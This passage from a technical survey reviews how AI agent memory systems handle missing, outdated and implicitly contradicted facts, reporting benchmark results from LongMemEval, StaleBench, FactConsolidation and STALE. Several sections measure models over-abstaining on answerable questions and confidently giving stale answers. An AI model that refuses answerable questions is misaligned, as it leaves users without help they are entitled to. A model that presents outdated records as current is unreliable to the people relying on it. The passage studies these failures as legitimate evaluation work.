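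The complaint about refusals is reasonable. If the search finds the right record and the model still declines because the question is a little vague, the low score reflects the model's caution more than the quality of the memory system. Such over-abstention would also annoy users. But a prompt that pushes the model to answer ambiguous questions may also push it to answer unanswerable ones, since neither kind quite matches its records.

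The new prompts raised Memanto's score from 77.0% to 79.2%, a net gain of 11 questions. The system may have stopped refusing 11 questions it could answer. It may also have gained 16 that way and lost five correct abstentions, or the new judge may have been more lenient. Abtahi and colleagues changed both prompts at once and report no separate abstention score, so their results don't show which of these happened.

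Nothing in Hindsight's paper suggests that its judge was lenient about abstention. Latimer and colleagues' judge instructions for the other question types closely follow LongMemEval's wording, and their abstention instructions still require the response to identify the question as unanswerable. Any pressure to answer would come from the answer-generation prompt, which the paper's appendix omits. The claim that Hindsight's prompts reduce refusals comes from Abtahi and colleagues.

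One prompt in that appendix does protect against a different error. After Hindsight answers a question, a model extracts opinions from the answer to store. The prompt tells the model to skip statements such as "I don't have enough information". Without that rule, the agent could store such a statement as an opinion and keep it after the user had supplied the missing fact.

The gap between the two systems' best scores is 1.6 points, or eight questions, and they used different judges (GPT-OSS-120B for Hindsight and Claude Sonnet 4 for Memanto). Abtahi and colleagues also estimate from manual inspection that about 5% of LongMemEval's questions have ambiguous or inconsistent labels. That would be about 25 questions, nearly as many as the benchmark has for abstention. Ranking the leading systems by overall accuracy is therefore fragile, and it is almost no help in choosing an agent that notices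 missing facts.

### Why a search rarely comes back empty

In most memory systems, the records a model receives look much the same whether or not the needed fact is stored, so the model is less likely to detect that it's missing. A similarity search converts the question and the stored records into lists of numbers and returns the records whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some record is always closest, so the search returns records even when none of them answers the question. For the uncle question, Hindsight retrieved 71 memories, including the niece's cake, a recipe for barbecue ribs and the user's 2018 Ford Mustang.

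The way Hindsight combines its searches also discards a useful clue. It searches by meaning, keywords, links between records and dates, then gives each record f a score based on its rank in each list:

score(f) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(f))

Here k is a constant and the sum runs over the four lists. A record that comes first in all four gets the same score whether it answers the question perfectly or is just the least irrelevant record in the store. A second model then compares the records with the question and reorders them. Hindsight adds records from the top of the reordered list until it reaches a token limit. The length of the result depends mostly on that limit, so it doesn't indicate whether the search found an answer.

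Abstaining when no record reaches a minimum similarity is unreliable because similarity mostly measures whether two texts share a topic. The record about the niece's cake is very similar to a question about baking for an uncle, while the right record for a long question about several subjects may be less similar to that question. A threshold strict enough to exclude the cake would also exclude many right answers.

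Memanto's development shows how much a strict search can lower the score. With a similarity threshold of 0.15 and at most ten records, it scored 56.6%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 and allowing 40 records raised the score to 77.0%. After the change of prompts, a threshold of 0.05 and up to 100 records raised it from 79.2% to 85.0%. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that a memory system should retrieve generously and let the model ignore what it doesn't need. This is good advice for the 470 answerable questions, but for the other 30 it gives the model more related records that don't contain the answer, and the model must recognize by itself that the fact is missing.

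Models had trouble abstaining in earlier work on question answering from retrieved documents. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated cases in which the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question from cases in which it didn't. Large models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did well when the text was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even with sufficient text. Those models are old now, but the distinction is still useful for agents with memory, because a record can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it.

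A model could avoid the search problem by reading the whole history. Current models can fit 115,000 tokens in a prompt, so they can check directly that the user never mentioned baking for an uncle. Vectorize, which was promoting its own benchmark, complains in *Agent Memory Benchmark* (2026) that LongMemEval and a similar test "now mostly measure whether your LLM can read". The complaint is sound for the shorter setting. But an agent with years of records can't read everything before each answer, so it needs another way to find out what its store lacks.

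### What a store has to write down

One option is to give the agent a summary of the store before it searches. Mullick and Tüzün tested a summary that lists how many records are active, superseded, retracted or expired, and the names of the attributes they describe. One name is "hiking_preference", but the summary doesn't include the preference itself.

Mullick and Tüzün ask whether an agent could use such a summary to make two judgments. The coverage judgment is whether the store holds anything relevant to the question. The obligation judgment is whether it holds a "forbidding record", a record that is no longer active and would make the answer wrong if the agent used it. In their example of the cancelled Saturday hike, the plan is the forbidding record and the cancellation is the evidence against using it.

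The same record can be forbidding for one question and the right answer to another, as with old addresses. A question about what has changed never has a forbidding record, because the agent needs both the old and new values.

For the main experiment, Mullick and Tüzün wrote 148 questions and asked each of them about three versions of the same store. One question was about what to expect on the user's next trip to Carnival in Brazil. The summaries of the three versions differed only in these lines:

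| | Trip is on | Trip is cancelled | Store has no such trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the category | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| Active records | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| Retracted records | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "trip_plan" among the attribute names | yes | yes | no |

Since the wording of the question is the same each time, a model can't guess the right version from the question alone.

The table also shows what the store has to record. The agent needs the attribute names to judge coverage, and it needs a record of the cancelled trip, marked as retracted, to judge whether something forbids an answer. If the store deleted the trip, the last two versions would look identical, and the agent would say "I have no record of a trip" when it should say that the trip is off. Hiding the record from searches causes a similar problem. Mullick and Tüzün's FR-Bank hides retracted records by default, and it passed only 5%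 of questions about retracted plans in its published evaluation.

The names also have to be specific. If a store filed the niece's cake under "birthday_baking", that name would appear in the summary and suggest the store covered the uncle question. The agent would then have to catch the mismatch when it read the record, as it does now.

Mullick and Tüzün's main results concern forbidding records. They measured how often a reader gave a higher probability to a store with a forbidding record than to one without, so guessing would score 0.50. The readers included five language models and a simple lookup, which uses no generative model and checks how similar the question is to the listed names of inactive attributes. The normal summary names the superseded attributes but only counts the retracted and expired records. A fuller version names all three kinds.

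| | Superseded attributes named | All inactive attributes named |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | – |

With the normal summary, replacing the lookup with Opus 5 raised the score by 0.07, while keeping the lookup and adding the missing names raised it by 0.11. Better records therefore seem more useful to a developer than a better model, at least when the lists are short.

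The three stronger models did better with the normal summary because they used the counts. In the Carnival example, they could infer from the one retracted record that something in the category had been called off. When Mullick and Tüzün moved the extra count to a different version of the store, these models' scores fell by about 0.3, while the two smaller models showed no reliable change.

Longer lists made the choice of model matter more. The accurate summaries listed only 2.6 superseded names on average. When Mullick and Tüzün padded the lists to 60 names, longer than the tested stores produced, the lookup's score for superseded facts fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Luna's and Sol's scores fell by only 0.06 to 0.07, but Opus 5's fell along with the lookup's.

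Those summaries were built from correct labels, which a working system wouldn't have. With FR-Bank's own error-prone labels, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 0.73 to 0.60, Haiku 4.5's from 0.82 to 0.71 and the lookup's from 0.75 to 0.59. So a summary can mislead an agent if the write path has marked the wrong records.

Mullick and Tüzün used only synthetic stores and left it to a later study to test whether better judgments lead to better answers. An agent could correctly judge that a trip in its store was cancelled, but then search, find the original plan and answer from it.

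## Old and new versions of a fact side by side: StaleBench and an obsolete-fact experiment

An agent searching its memory store can find the right record together with an older version of the same fact. *StaleBench*, by S M Mahbub Murshed, measures how often this happens and how it affects the answers. In the paper's opening example, an agent stores that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. Someone then asks which team he rides for now.

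The benchmark has 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams, employers and political parties. They come from Wikidata, an open database that records the years in which each fact held, so the labels don't depend on any memory system. Murshed turned each version of a fact into a short statement and added the statements to the store in date order, with the year as metadata. Each question names the subject but not the answer. The results below come from 468 facts that Murshed did not use for tuning.

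Both versions match such a question about equally well because both contain the name used in it. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of queries and the current one first for 46.4%, about as well as a random choice between versions would do. The current version came first 48% of the time for facts with two versions and 29% of the time for facts with three or more.

A simple fix is to take the two most similar statements and put the newer one first. This raised the share of queries with the current version on top to 92.5%. For facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53.3%, because the newest version may not be among the two. The fix also leaves the old version in the results, so the reader, which gets the top five statements, may still see it.

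### What the old version does to the reader

Murshed's measure for this is contamination@k, the share of queries for which the top k results contain both a current and an outdated version of the fact in question. For N queries,

contamination@k = (1/N) · Σ c(q)

where c(q) is 1 if the top k results for query q contain both versions and 0 if they don't. Plain similarity search had a contamination@5 of 97.4%. Reranking by date had exactly the same figure, since it only changes the order.

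Low contamination is not always good. If a store has lost the current version of a fact and returns only the old one, contamination is zero because no results contradict each other. Murshed therefore reports contamination together with current@k, the share of queries whose top k results include the current version.

To find out how much contamination matters, Murshed compared two policies that return the same first result for every one of the 468 queries. Both identify the subject of the question and rank that subject's statements by date. One keeps every version, while the other also replaces the old version when a new one arrives. Two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and the larger GLM-4.6, then answered from the top five results:

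| | Keeps every version | Replaces old versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version first | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Contamination@5 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B right, no dates shown | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 right, no dates shown | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B right, years shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 right, years shown | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the policies differ by 65.6 percentage points for one reader and 29.5 for the other. The first result is the same under both policies, so the difference must come from the other four. A developer who checked only whether the current version came first would see no difference between the policies.

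The order of the statements explains much of Qwen2.5-14B's drop in accuracy. It answered correctly 99.1% of the time when given only the current statement, 85.0% when one outdated statement came before it, and 31.4% when the outdated statement came after it. The model largely repeats whichever statement comes last. Reranking puts the current version at the top of the list, farthest from the question, so it lowered this model's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. When Murshed reversed the reranked list, accuracy rose to 70.3%. Order affected GLM-4.6 much less, but a single outdated statement in either position lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

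A model that sees two teams for Sagan and no dates cannot tell which is newer. The honest response is to name both teams or say that the records disagree. Qwen2.5-14B almost never did so. When the old versions were present, its outdated answers rose by 64.5 points, and its answers naming both values rose by 1.9. For GLM-4.6, the increases were 19.2 and 11.1 points. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from failing to abstain.

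Showing the years nearly closed the gap for both readers. It is also the easiest change for a developer to make, if the store keeps a correct date for each record.

### Overwriting a record or marking it as invalid

Before anyone asks a question, a store can also overwrite the old version, or keep it but mark it as invalid so that searches prefer the valid one. Either way, the system first has to detect that the two statements describe the same fact.

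With a good detector, which matched exact names from a list of subjects, overwriting and marking each put the current version first for 97.2% of queries and had no contamination. Overwriting left 467 records and marking left 995, so keeping the history roughly doubled the size of the store without reducing accuracy.

Overwriting and marking differ when the detector makes mistakes. With a cruder detector, which treated two statements as the same fact if their similarity exceeded a threshold, overwriting did slightly better than marking (85.9% against 82.1%). But 73 of the 482 overwrites replaced a record about some other fact, and 26 facts had no record left. An agent with such a store can't know that it once had the answer. If those records had only been marked as invalid, someone could restore them.

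Murshed also reimplemented ERASE, a method in which a language model reviews the five nearest stored facts whenever a statement arrives and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the resulting store. When Qwen2.5-14B also made the decisions, it deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of facts, no version, old or new, remained in the search results.

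Overwriting also relies on statements arriving in the right order. If the parcel assistant imports an old email with the Mill Lane address after the user has announced her move, a store that always keeps the latest arrival will replace her new address with the old one. Murshed simulated this by delivering the last two versions of some facts in the wrong order. The share of queries that ranked the current version first fell from 97.2% to 87.5% with 10% of facts affected, and to 72.9% with 25% affected. Contamination stayed at zero, so for the affected facts the reader received a single outdated record with no sign of a contradiction, and had no basis for abstaining.

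The store can avoid this by overwriting only when the incoming statement has a later date, which kept the figure at 97.2% in the same test. The figure fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates instead, so the developer has to decide whether to trust the dates or the order of arrival.

Detecting that two statements describe the same fact is harder in ordinary writing than these figures suggest, because people give a full name once and then shorten it. When later statements used "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the score for overwriting fell from 97.2% to 16.9% with exact name matching and from 85.9% to 51.3% with the similarity threshold. Asking GLM-4.6 to match the statements gave 45.9%, mainly because it did not merge records that belonged together. These statements still gave the new value explicitly, whereas Chao and colleagues test updates that the user only implies.

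### What Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem did

Murshed ran three memory libraries on 150 of the facts. Qwen2.5-14B managed the records and answered the questions, without dates. The last column shows results for the same test with shortened names.

| | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Reader right | Reader right, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
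| Mem0 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid records first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |

In the older Mem0 release, a model decides whether each incoming statement should add, update or delete a memory. Over 329 statements, that release made 149 updates and 31 deletions and ended with 238 memories. Release 2.0.11 skips that step when it saves a statement. It made no updates and ended with 857 memories, more than two per statement, because it splits statements into parts. A developer who upgraded would have lost the step with no change in the documented interface.

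The older release's updates were also unreliable. For 84 of the 150 questions, the search returned a memory that Mem0 had marked as updated but whose text still gave the old value. An agent that took a recent update time as proof that a fact was current would accept these old values. When GLM-4.6 managed the records, with a different prompt for extracting facts, the updates rewrote the text, so the fault depends partly on the model. Neither release returns a date of validity, so the simple fix of showing the dates to the reader isn't possible.

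Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory product Zep, marks outdated records as invalid. It did this well, with 157 invalidations for 179 changes. But its default search didn't use these marks, and it ranked an invalid record above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. When Murshed put the valid records first, the reader's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3% with no extra model calls.

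Overwriting old values in place worked fairly well for LangMem with Qwen2.5-14B. With GLM-4.6, LangMem produced career histories instead, such as a list of a motorcycle racer's teams from 2000 to 2021, and the reader's accuracy fell to 61.3%. About a quarter of the top-ranked memories mentioned a year after 2020, although none of the source statements went past 2020. GLM-4.6 had added information from its training. Some of those additions were true, so the benchmark's 2020 cut-off accounts for part of the drop. But nobody reading such a record could tell which parts came from the source statements.

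Murshed calls these comparisons the narrowest evidence in the paper because they rest on 150 facts and one reader. They still show that a store can hold the information needed to settle a conflict while the reader never receives it.

### One obsolete statement among four

An outdated statement might do harm simply by making the prompt longer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues tested this with FactConsolidation, a task from the benchmark MemoryAgentBench (Hu, Wang and McAuley, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, 2025). The task gives an agent a numbered list of facts and the rule that a higher number means a newer fact. Many of the updates are false on purpose. For instance, the list first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later names Thomas Kyd, so the right answer is "Thomas Kyd".

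Poikarayil and colleagues first varied how much text the search returned. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of 100 questions correctly with about four statements per question, but only 32% with about 34, even though the newest statement was always present. This result does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the old statement, which was already in the shorter prompts.

Their main experiment keeps the length constant by always giving the model four statements. It uses the 74 questions for which the list contains an older version of the fact. In the first condition, the model gets the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the second, the obsolete statement replaces one of the unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. The two models gave 50 wrong answers in total, and the researchers' scoring classified all of them as the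 obsolete value.

The prompt stated that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones, so both models had the information to choose correctly. But most of the obsolete values are true in the real world, so the new values conflicted with what the models had learned in training. For example, the correct answer for the capital of Australia was Oderzo, although the older statement and the models' training both supported Canberra. Without any statements, Qwen2.5-7B got none of the 74 questions right. A model that answers Canberra fails the task, but keeping the learned answer might be useful outside a benchmark. For a fact such as a user's new address, the model's weights contain no competing value.

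Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a record's age from the effect of its familiarity. Murshed's results help a little, because swapping the order of the same two real statements moved Qwen2.5-14B from 85.0% to 31.4%. Familiarity can't explain that change, since the model's prior knowledge was the same in both cases. But 7B and 14B models from one family are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The 14B model lost far less than the 7B one, and a frontier model told the numbering rule might lose almost nothing.

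### A prompt that encouraged UNKNOWN

Before settling on that prompt, Poikarayil and colleagues had run Qwen2.5-7B with one that encouraged the answer UNKNOWN. On the same 74 questions, they added the old statement, unrelated statements, or both to the newest one:

| Statements supplied | Newest value | Old value | UNKNOWN | Other | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest and three unrelated | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 | 54% | 97.5% |
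| Old, newest and two unrelated | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 | 49% | 25% |
| Old and newest | 11 | 16 | 45 | 2 | 39% | 38% |

In the equal-size comparison (the first two rows), adding the old statement produced 27 more stale answers and only four more UNKNOWNs. Coverage fell only slightly, from 54% to 49%, but selective accuracy fell from 97.5% to 25%. A user who had learned to trust this model's answers would have had no warning that three out of four were now wrong.

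The shorter prompts show the same result more clearly. The model declined 46 questions when it saw only the newest statement and 45 when it saw the old and new statements together. The direct contradiction had no visible effect on how often it abstained.

The model was probably not reacting to a conflict between statements, because it read only one uncontradicted statement for each question. On the 26 questions that had no older version, it read the newest statement and got 25 right, but it declined most of the other 74. The main difference is that the statements for those 74 clash with general knowledge. If that is why the model abstained, the same prompt would offer little protection against two conflicting addresses that the model has never seen.

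Under the task's numbering rule, every UNKNOWN in the table is also over-abstention, because the newest statement was always present. The scoring rule with a penalty of L for each wrong answer gives a rough idea of whether the caution was worthwhile. With the old statement present among unrelated ones, the cautious prompt scores 9 − 27L over the 74 questions, and the final prompt, with 33 right answers and 41 wrong ones, scores 33 − 41L. The cautious prompt is ahead only when L is above about 1.7. At such penalties both scores are far below zero, which is the score for declining every question.

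Poikarayil and colleagues treat this run as exploratory and sensitive to prompt wording. Its evidence on abstention is suggestive because it directly tests whether a conflict affects one model's "I don't know" answers, but it would need repeating with stronger models and facts that don't contradict their training.

### Settling recency in code

If models choose badly between versions, ordinary code could choose for them. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, proposed this for FactConsolidation. A language model reads the search results and lists every statement that matches the question, without choosing between them. A line of code then returns the value with the highest number, or "no answer" if the list is empty. This method scored 10.8 points higher on average than asking the model to answer directly.

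The title suggests that models are bad at working out which fact is newest. A later version of the paper, retitled *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tests that claim by letting the model make the final choice from the same kind of list. The columns are the length of the fact list in tokens, and the figures are the percentages that GPT-4o mini got right:

| | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K | Average |
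|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63 | 70 | 75 | 61 | 67.2 |
| Model lists matches, then model chooses | 70 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 76.0 |
| Model lists matches, then code chooses | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 78.0 |

Code added 2.0 points on average and nothing at the longest length. Most of the gain came with the separate listing step. However, the direct method also ran at a higher temperature, which makes output more random, so the listing step may not account for all of that gain. Reddy and Challaram therefore revised their conclusion to say that a model can usually apply a rule about dates once it has a short, clean list of candidates, but has more trouble when it must find the candidates, ignore what it learned in training and apply the rule all at once.

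Code still has advantages that an average doesn't capture. It gives the same result for the same list, and a developer can inspect the list when something goes wrong. An abstention rule can also use the list. An empty list suggests that the search found no matching fact, and two values with the same date mean that the newest-wins rule can't decide. A reader that goes straight from search results to an answer has no list to check. However, the list can be empty by mistake. In a rough check of about 30 wrong answers, Reddy and Challaram found that around 10% came from the model listing nothing although a valid statement was there.

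The method did no better on real questions about changing facts. On 45 LongMemEval questions about facts that users had updated, it got 26 right and the direct method got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. One question it got wrong asked for the user's previous status, so the newest value was the wrong answer. Another needed information from a whole period. Three needed a "yes" or "no", but the code returned the stored fact. A system would have to identify the type of question before applying the rule.

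### When to resolve a conflict and when to ask

The rule also assumes that the newer record is meant to replace the older one. *MemTxn* (2026), a design for memory updates that also selects the newest version in code, acknowledges that the code applies a rule about dates and does not establish what is true.

*MemConflict* (2026), a benchmark for conflicting memories, separates true updates from incompatible claims and from values that depend on a condition. The user's message about her move is a true update, so the parcel assistant should use the new value. Her home and office addresses depend on a condition, so keeping only the newer one would discard a fact that is still true.

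The agent should hold back when claims are incompatible. *MoM* (2026) proposes a memory system with an explicit way to record disputes and includes a test of 140 cases. In each case, two reports put the same object in different places, nothing indicates which report is newer or more reliable, and a later check settles where the object is. The system saved both reports as contested and flagged the conflict every time someone asked before the check. After the check, it was right 97.9% of the time.

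A store that keeps only the last report would return one location with high confidence and be right half the time. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a coin flip has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so interrupting the user, which has a penalty of 0.4, is better.

Choosing between conflicting reports too early can also make the later answer wrong. In the same test, Graphiti left both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases, and it was right 39.3% of the time after the check. A store that kept both reports as plain text avoided the early choice and detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but it gave the right location in only 57.1% of cases once the evidence was in. The agent has to keep the conflict open until evidence arrives and then record the decision.

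*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicts that have no newest valid answer. A rule written in code will still produce an answer for these conflicts unless its designer lets it return no answer. When two records have the same date, *MemTxn* breaks the tie by the order of the sources and then by an identification number. That makes the result repeatable, but if the records give different addresses for a user, neither the order nor the number shows where she lives, so an agent with a parcel to send should ask her.

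## Facts made stale by implication: the STALE benchmark

In StaleBench, the newer statement always gives the new value, but people often reveal a change without stating it. Chao and colleagues describe a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user reports breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling or contradict the first, but if the user then asks for help planning that week's commute, the assistant should not suggest cycling.

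Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. The new message, combined with general knowledge, must rule out something that an earlier message supported, and no message may state outright that the old fact has ended, as "I no longer cycle" would.

In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute of the user. For the Seattle resident who later sets up utilities in Portland, that attribute is where they live. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines an older belief about another. The broken leg, for example, changes the user's health and undermines a belief about commuting. Type II is harder because the agent also has to work out that the two attributes are connected.

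An implicit conflict often invalidates an old value without supplying a new one. The broken leg rules out the bike, but the assistant can't tell from it whether the user now takes a taxi or works from home. Similarly, suppose the parcel assistant's user asks how to register with a doctor in another city. The Mill Lane address may now be out of date, and the store holds no replacement, so the assistant should ask for the current address before it ships anything.

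### Three questions about each change

STALE has 400 scenarios, 200 of each type. To build them, Chao and colleagues listed 104 attributes of a user's life, such as bedtime, pets and debt. One language model wrote a statement that gives an attribute a value. A second model wrote a later statement that conflicts with the first only by implication, and checked the pair. Researchers then reviewed every scenario, edited the weak ones, and rejected those in which the statements were too loosely linked or the change was too obvious.

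Models simulated a chat around each of the two statements. Chao and colleagues placed these chats among unrelated ones from LongMemEval, in a history of 50 chats and about 150,000 tokens. They removed unrelated chats that could add to or contradict the facts, and dated the questions so that the change still applied. For example, a question about commuting would be dated before the leg had healed.

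Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in all, and the model answers each one separately:

| Question | Example | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognizing that the old fact may no longer hold |
| Premise | Can you suggest a scenic new route for the user's bike commute? | Rejecting the premise or acknowledging the change |
| Task | How should I get to the office for tomorrow's meeting? | A plan that fits the new situation |

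A response to a direct question passes if it raises the possibility of a change, but a plain "I don't know" fails. A vague plan fails on a task question. These rules are reasonable, since the history contains evidence of the change. But every scenario includes a change, so STALE can't detect over-abstention. An assistant that answered every direct question with "that may have changed" could pass all 400 of them without reading the history.

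### Recognizing a change and acting on it

The table gives the percentage of questions that each system passed. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o mini, and the other rows show models that received the history directly.

| | Type I direct | Type I premise | Type I task | Type II direct | Type II premise | Type II task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
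| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the plain models, with 55.2% overall. On Type I scenarios, it passed 92% of direct questions about the change but only 30% of premise questions, which assume the old fact. So in at least 62% of these scenarios, it passed the direct question but failed the premise question.

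How much this matters depends on who is asking. If the cyclist asks for a new route to work, the request is some evidence that the leg has healed. STALE's premise questions instead refer to "the user" in the third person, as a colleague or another agent might. Agents in a workflow do receive such requests from people or programs that don't have the update.

Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models, which is how much a model draws on one part of its input while processing another. The models gave little attention to the old chat while processing the new one, so there was little sign that they had reconciled the two before reaching the question. On task questions, correct answers coincided with relatively more attention to the new chat. The samples were small, and attention alone doesn't establish what caused an answer.

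### Retrieved evidence that doesn't change the answer

LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems in the test, so Chao and colleagues traced where it went wrong. Its search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of direct and premise questions and 67.8% of task questions. Even when the search returned the new evidence, LightMem failed 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of premise questions and 78.6% of task questions. Better retrieval alone would therefore have helped little.

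Premise questions repeat the old fact, so the old evidence came first in the search results for 84.5% of them. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and LightMem correctly said so when asked directly. But when it was asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the old Seattle memory ranked first and the best Austin memory tenth, and the reply began with advice about Seattle. Task questions don't mention the old fact, and the old evidence came first for only 25.5% of them, but most of the answers were still wrong.

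LightMem had already failed to resolve these conflicts when writing to memory. It compared new evidence with the three most similar stored entries, which included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, or about 2% of all cases. In the rest, the old entry stayed in the store with nothing to show that it was out of date.

### How CUPMem retires old facts

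CUPMem is a prototype by Chao and colleagues that resolves such conflicts when the new evidence arrives. It sorts facts about the user into ten areas of life, each with slots such as "current commute mode". It extracts from a new chat only statements about the user's present state. It files the broken leg under health and mobility.

CUPMem then looks for older memories the change might affect. It searches the new fact's own area, other areas that a language model predicts the change will affect, and a limited selection from the rest of the store. For a broken leg, those other areas include routine and transport, where the bike commute is stored. A search for text similar to "broken leg" could easily miss that memory.

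For each older memory on this list, a language model chooses one of four labels:

- **Keep** leaves the memory active.
- **Stale** archives it, so that it remains available as history.
- **Replace** puts a new value in its place.
- **Unknown** means that the old value is no longer safe to use but the evidence doesn't settle on a new one. CUPMem then marks the slot "unknown-current".

CUPMem identifies the facts a question presupposes and checks whether each is supported, outdated or unresolved. It doesn't use outdated or unresolved facts as premises, and it builds the answer from active memories. A request for a scenic cycling route should therefore fail this check before the model starts to write.

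The "unknown" label gives the agent a recorded reason to abstain. If the parcel user's address slot has this label, it means the assistant once had an address but should no longer use it. The assistant can then ask for the new address without searching again. The published scores don't measure how often CUPMem applied the label correctly, or how often the label led the assistant to ask the user a question.

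CUPMem scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o mini on its own. Its largest gains were on premise questions, where GPT-4o mini had scored zero. It passed about 90% of direct questions, but only 32% of Type I task questions and 43% of Type II ones. One likely reason is that the final check looks for assumptions in the question. "How should I get to the office?" contains none about cycling, so the model has to apply the injury to the plan by itself.

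The prototype also depends on its fixed list of slots, and it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Temporary changes are another difficulty, because none of the four labels marks a fact as stale for a limited time. A leg heals in a few months, but if the cyclist never reports the recovery, the assistant may keep suggesting taxis.

### Does a scorpion prove a move?

By definition, an implicit conflict requires the new message to rule out the old belief, but some Type II examples only make it doubtful. In one, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by relentless dry heat, in a boot. Chao and colleagues treat this as invalidating the belief that the user lives in Portland.

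The user was probably in a desert, but may have been visiting relatives or working there for a month. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in a given week 1 in 200 of the assistant's Portland users has recently moved to a desert and 1 in 100 is visiting one. If both groups are equally likely to find a scorpion in a boot, the chance that this user has moved is only one in three. Details that suggest a long stay would raise that chance, but it would still be sensible for the assistant to ask before doing a task that depends on the address.

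A response to one of STALE's direct questions passes if it treats the old fact as possibly outdated. For task questions, however, the rules require a plan that follows the new state, so the judge could fail a response that asks where the user lives now.

Other Type II scenarios give much stronger evidence that the old fact is stale. In one, a user who used to keep two nights a week free for friends starts a night-shift rotation and is usually free for only one evening, so the old routine clearly no longer fits. Without a count of the scenarios with weak evidence, it is hard to know how much of the gap between Type I and Type II comes from weaker reasoning and how much from weaker evidence.

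### Generated scenarios, a model as judge and a weak base model

Language models wrote all of STALE's scenarios. Each scenario contains a single change, but real users often change gradually or report several related changes at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best plain model in the test, also wrote the questions, which may have given it some advantage.

The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Chao and colleagues checked its verdicts against human labels on 240 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and found 95.8% agreement. The judge accepted only 2 of the 133 responses that people had marked wrong. On task questions, it rejected 7 of the 42 that people had marked right, so task scores may be a little low. If the same error rate applied to CUPMem, its 32% score on task questions would rise to about 38%, still far below its 91% on direct questions.

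A bigger concern is that all the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that was among the weakest in the test. Low scores for products such as Mem0 (8.3%) and Zep (6.0%) may mostly reflect how that model uses the records it receives. The comparison between CUPMem and plain GPT-4o mini is fairer because both use the same model, although CUPMem makes many more calls to it.

### Later results with stronger models

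Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reran CUPMem on a much stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B. CUPMem passed 75% of task questions on Type II scenarios, compared with 43% in the original test, and scored 80.6% overall. This suggests GPT-4o mini was a large part of the original problem. But the rerun had only 60 episodes and used a different setting, in which one agent leaves a team, four others change the shared work, and the first agent then returns with its old memories. CUPMem also used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as Xiong and colleagues' own method, which scored 58.9%.

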